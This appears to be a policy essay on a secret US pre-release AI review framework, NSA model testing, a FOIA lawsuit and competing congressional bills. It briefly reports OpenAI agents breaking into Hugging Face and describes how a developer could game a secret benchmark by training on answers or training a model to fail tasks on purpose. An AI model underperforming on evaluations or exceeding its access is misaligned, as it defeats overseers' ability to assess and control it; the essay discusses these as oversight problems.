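Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department's export control office gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with a directive on its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic suspended access to both worldwide. The government had never used this power to control access to an AI model, according to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), which the nonprofit filed in a lawsuit over the government's AI rules. Officials first allowed access to Mythos 5 only for a group of trusted partners, whose names they didn't publish. They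 lifted all the controls on June 30.

In late June, OpenAI limited access to its newest models to partners the government had vetted, at the government's request. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) also reports that Google gave the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before releasing it in July.

None of this contradicts the bar on licensing, which applies only to section 3. The government can still use export controls or other powers against a company that stays out. An analysis on Mondaq suggests that participation could become nearly mandatory, because a company that refused would risk national security scrutiny and damage to its reputation. That seems right, since after June any developer considering refusal had a recent example of what the government could do in 90 minutes.

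### The framework the White House would not publish

On August 3, 2026, a White House official said the voluntary framework was complete by the 60-day deadline. The official would not describe it, and said that just because things are unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone," according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already commented on a draft.

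The next day, White House staff went through the framework with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia. Uninvited companies did not learn what was in it, nor did allied governments that might hope to be trusted partners. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) noted that the order doesn't require the framework to be published.

Some of the framework's contents leaked. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) summarizes press reports based on people briefed about the meetings. They said the framework covers closed models with advanced capabilities that could threaten national security, but doesn't clearly define either part of this test. During the 30-day review, the model would stay in a high-security environment that logged all access, and the developer's employees would have restricted access to it. Officials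 from several agencies would conduct the review.

The framework excludes open-weight models, which anyone can download. This fits the administration's wish to see American open models adopted worldwide, which the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, described in Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). But it also means that the secret process covers only closed models, which outsiders are least able to test.

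### The NSA as tester and customer

In May, the Washington Post reported that the spy agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed over who should evaluate models, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026). The executive order settled much of that dispute in the NSA's favor.

In August the agency's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told an audience in Maryland, "We want access to all the models." He didn't name the companies the agency was talking to or say whether any had supplied an unreleased model. Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026) explains that "access" could mean using a model through a company's own service, running a copy on government computers, or getting access in order to test the security of classified networks.

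Kosiba was talking about both using and testing AI. In a June 5 memorandum, the president told intelligence and defense agencies to make the most advanced models available to their staff. The New York Times reported that the NSA was already using versions of Mythos experimentally, to test the defenses of US military networks and to see how well the model finds weaknesses in those of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran.

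The NSA therefore judges models that it also wants to use. It may have good reasons to want early access to a model with strong hacking skills and good relations with the company that makes it. There is no public evidence that these interests have affected any decision, but outsiders have no way to find out.

### The lawsuit over the framework

On August 7, Protect Democracy, which campaigns against authoritarian government, filed Freedom of Information Act requests with four agencies. It asked for the text of the framework, the names of the participating companies and the legal basis for the program, along with similar records about the vulnerability clearinghouse. It did not ask for the benchmark or the threshold. It sued on September 1 and asked the court to order the agencies to produce the records by the end of the month.

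The first 132 pages arrived within two weeks, with almost everything blacked out except the names of a few officials, such as the president's science adviser (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). The two sides then agreed on a narrower request.

In an October 30 letter, the Office of the National Cyber Director said it had found 30 records totaling 60 pages and was withholding every page. An index describes each record without revealing its contents. The table is based on the description of the letter and index in Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026).

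| Record | Date | Pages | Reasons for withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | July 31, 2026 | 7 | National security; a law protecting shared cyber information; internal deliberations or legal advice |
| Draft executive order on AI security | May 24, 2026 | 7 | Internal deliberations or legal advice |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access | June 25 to September 17, 2026 | 46 | National security; the law on cyber information; confidential business information |

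The agencies probably disclosed more in the index than they intended. In August it was unclear whether the framework was final, and Forlini described the August 4 meeting as a review of a draft. The date on the seven-page document supports the official who said the framework was complete by the deadline.

The 28 messages also indicate that the government was approving trusted partners while the public was still asking whether the program had started. Kosiba's remarks in August hadn't settled that question. The first message predates the framework by more than a month, so officials seem to have begun choosing partners before they finished writing the rules.

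According to the index, the partner lists came from confidential customer lists that companies had submitted, so companies seem to nominate partners from their own customers. A small hospital or an independent software developer that isn't already a customer may have no obvious way to become a partner.

### How strong are the government's reasons?

The national security exemption covers only information that officials have properly classified, but the August remark implied that the framework was unclassified. Officials may have classified it later, which the rules have long allowed even after a request arrives, or it might include details of the classified threshold. The government hasn't publicly explained the discrepancy.

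The 2015 law on sharing cyber information could plausibly cover material a company sent in, but it's less clear how it would cover rules that officials wrote themselves.

The exemption for internal deliberations usually protects drafts and advice, so it fits the May draft better than a finished framework. The government also claims a protection for presidential communications, which can cover final documents. But in 2013 a judge in the same federal court ordered the government to release an unclassified presidential directive on foreign aid, partly because the government had distributed it widely. Another judge wouldn't have to follow that decision, and officials have shown the AI framework to companies under confidential terms.

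The business exemption is probably the strongest argument for withholding the partner lists, since a company's customer list is often a trade secret. It wouldn't protect general criteria for choosing partners.

Agencies must also release any part of a record that they can reasonably separate from the secret parts. The letter says none of the 60 pages contains such a part. That is hard to believe of the framework, unless it omits the 30-day limit and the other terms that the order made public. A judge can check such claims by reading the withheld records in private. Bot Mutiny found no ruling on these claims as of early November.

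### The case for secrecy

Test questions lose much of their value once developers have them. Suppose a benchmark has 100 hacking tasks and the threshold is 60. A model that can really do 50 of them might score 70 if its developer had trained it on the answers to 20 more, and the NSA would wrongly conclude that it had passed the threshold. A developer that wanted to avoid the label could train a model that can do 70 tasks to fail 15 of them, and the NSA would wrongly conclude that it fell short.

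Attackers could also learn from the questions in a hacking test, which may include unpatched flaws or methods that the NSA uses itself. The Next Web argues that even a published framework would show sophisticated adversaries what the government checks and what it doesn't. For example, if a foreign intelligence service knew that the benchmark covered websites but not factory equipment, it could look for models that were good at attacking factories.

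Companies also have secrets to protect, since a thorough review might reveal how a developer built its model or which weaknesses its own testers had found. The order promises to protect such information, and few companies would volunteer without that protection. The Congressional Research Service warns that collecting so much sensitive material in federal systems could attract hackers, which is a reason to limit what the government keeps as well as what it publishes.

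### The case for openness

The companies that weren't at the August meeting stand to lose most from the secrecy. Fortune (2026) reported that much of the industry didn't know which models the framework included, what the thresholds were or who the trusted partners would be. A small developer can't tell whether its next model will need a 30-day review. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had been able to comment on a draft.

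Secrecy also makes favoritism harder to detect. If one bank gets a powerful model a month before its competitors, it can fix its systems first, and the competitors may never know why they weren't chosen. Protect Democracy's lead lawyer, Deana El-Mallawany, told Marcus that secret terms were "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse." She offered no evidence that officials had abused the process. But any government would be tempted to misuse the power to choose who gets a valuable product early, and publishing the criteria would be an easy safeguard.

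In September, more than two dozen groups from the left and right asked the White House to release the framework (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). In a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), they argued that Congress needs to see the framework while it is writing its own rules for frontier AI. Protect Democracy made a similar point about California, where state legislators were about to vote on AI standards without knowing what the federal government already required.

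The secrecy also keeps information from researchers. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI published a 37-page report on what had gone wrong. The evaluators METR and Redwood Research examined about 1,300 records of the agents' work and published their own analysis the same day. Within about six weeks, the public knew far more about one of OpenAI's worst failures than about the government's rules for preventing another. Protect Democracy points out that people working on this kind of failure can't tell whether the government's review tests for it.

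In his June letter about the NIST center, Senator Ted Budd argued that open findings help later researchers and the companies that design tests. He also supported the NSA's role and wanted the two agencies to work together, so he evidently saw no conflict between a classified benchmark and published research.

### Hiding the questions without hiding the rules

Judging each part of the process separately resolves much of the disagreement. The table gives a rough assessment of the likely effect of publishing each part.

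| Part of the process | Could developers game the test? | Could it help attackers? | Would it expose company secrets? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test questions and answers | Yes | Yes | No |
| Exact pass mark | Yes | A little | No |
| General description of the threshold | A little | A little | No |
| Whether a named model is covered | No | Possibly | Possibly, before release |
| Length of the review and who conducts it | No | Hardly | No |
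| How a developer can object | No | No | No |
| Criteria for trusted partners | No | Hardly | No |
| Names of trusted partners | No | Possibly, by making them targets | Often |

The arguments for secrecy are strong for the test questions and fairly strong for the exact cutoff score. The agencies could still describe the cutoff in words, for example by saying that a model is covered if it can break into a typical company network without human help. A developer would then know roughly whether its model was covered but couldn't train it to score just below the cutoff.

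NIST's AI Technology Evaluation already divides things up this way, with hidden test data and published scoring formulas.

It is harder to decide whether a model's result should be secret. Criminals could use a high score to choose which model to steal or misuse, and a label published before release might reveal a company's plans. But in July 2026 the NIST center published hacking scores for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, so the government evidently considers some such results safe to release. The NSA could publish a model's label once the model was on sale, since its hacking ability would soon become obvious anyway.

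The agencies may have good reason to keep the names of trusted partners secret, because an attacker could target a power company to get at the model it was testing. They could instead publish the number of partners in each industry, which would show whether rural hospitals were getting access or only large banks.

None of the arguments for secrecy justifies hiding how long a review takes, which offices conduct it or how a company can challenge a decision. An adversary gains almost nothing from knowing these things. The Next Web's point about revealing what the government checks is a reason to black out a list of tests, but not to withhold all seven pages.

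In an August letter released by the Office of Senator Gillibrand (2026), senators asked the administration to explain its policy in an unclassified reply, with a classified annex if necessary. The White House could publish its own framework in the same format. The senators also called for a public framework in law, so that companies and their customers can "understand the rules of the road."

### Who could check the tests?

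Someone has to be able to check the secret questions for mistakes, because publishing the rules would not show whether the questions were any good. If the benchmark were too easy, the NSA might label harmless models and delay them needlessly. If it left out an important kind of attack, dangerous models could be released without delay.

The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch errors. Dual_EC, the flawed standard that the NSA supplied, is a good reason to take this objection seriously.

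The group proposes using federally funded research centers, which are private or university organizations that do long-term technical work for the government. Its candidates include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, and a center run by MITRE. These centers already have secure buildings and experience in AI and cybersecurity. Because their contracts restrict outside work, they don't depend on money from AI developers. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.

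These centers are more independent of AI companies than a commercial auditor would be, but less independent of the government. The centers the group names already work with the agencies that run the benchmark, and the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would decide which of them qualified. An assessor might hesitate to tell an important customer that its test was poor, and could rarely say so in public. The centers would be better at finding technical mistakes than at reassuring people who distrust the NSA.

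The group admits that the proposal would also take time. Having an assessor examine every model would use up part of the 30 days. It might be better for the assessor to check the benchmark itself and a sample of past decisions once or twice a year. The assessor could then publish a short statement on whether the questions measured what the NSA said they did, without revealing any of them.

The group also proposes that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organization does. For instance, a water company might qualify because thousands of people depend on its systems, even if it isn't already an AI company's customer. This would be easier to introduce than the group's other proposal because no one would need to see classified material.

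Congress can do some checking. Its intelligence committees oversee the NSA and can ask for classified briefings, though they have few staff who could judge a hacking benchmark. They could ask the NSA to let the NIST center run its own tests on the same models. If the two agencies ranked the models very differently, the committees would have a reason to look more closely, even if they couldn't follow every question.

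### What the bills in Congress would change

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals for regulating frontier AI, none of which is law. Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, and let the government block dangerous models. That would be a large change from section 3, under which a developer can ignore the review.

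| Proposal | Sponsor | Main difference from the others |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Representative Lori Trahan | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Requires approval before an advanced model's release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Has one Republican backer | Puts government evaluators inside AI companies |

The MONITOR Act would create the kind of advance permission that section 3 expressly doesn't authorize. A company with something to hide couldn't avoid a test by declining to take part. But approval could become slow, and Sacks's worry about delays would apply more strongly if a company couldn't release its model until officials had finished.

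The SAFE AI Act would probably give testers the best view of a model. An evaluator who works inside a company can watch how a model develops and ask about strange results, while one who gets 30 days sees only the nearly finished product. But evaluators inside a company could come to depend on the goodwill of the people they work beside. The draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, so a company like Hugging Face could have a clearer claim after a break-in. Such lawsuits could make test records public even if no agency published them.

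The FRONTIER Act would give the regulator no binding federal safety standards to enforce. The regulator's power to block a dangerous model could still have a strong effect, but developers might find it harder to predict when that power would be used. They make a similar complaint about the present system.

All three proposals would give a civilian department a much larger role in testing. This would partly address the concern about the NSA judging products it wants to use, although the agency could keep running its own benchmark. The NSA would still know the most about foreign hackers, so a Commerce regulator would probably need its help.

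Any of the three would make more of the rules public, because Congress publishes its laws. Agencies usually have to propose regulations and take comments before adopting them, so a small developer could object to a threshold before it took effect. If a regulator blocked a company's model, the company could challenge the decision in court, where the regulator would have to give reasons.

The NIST center, which is already part of the Commerce Department, has published very little about individual American models. A new regulator in the same department could publish just as little unless the law required it to release test scores. None of the three proposals would override stronger state laws, so a state could try to require more disclosure from developers, but it couldn't make a federal agency publish its tests.

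Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not start until 18 months after it became law, while developers now release new models every few weeks.
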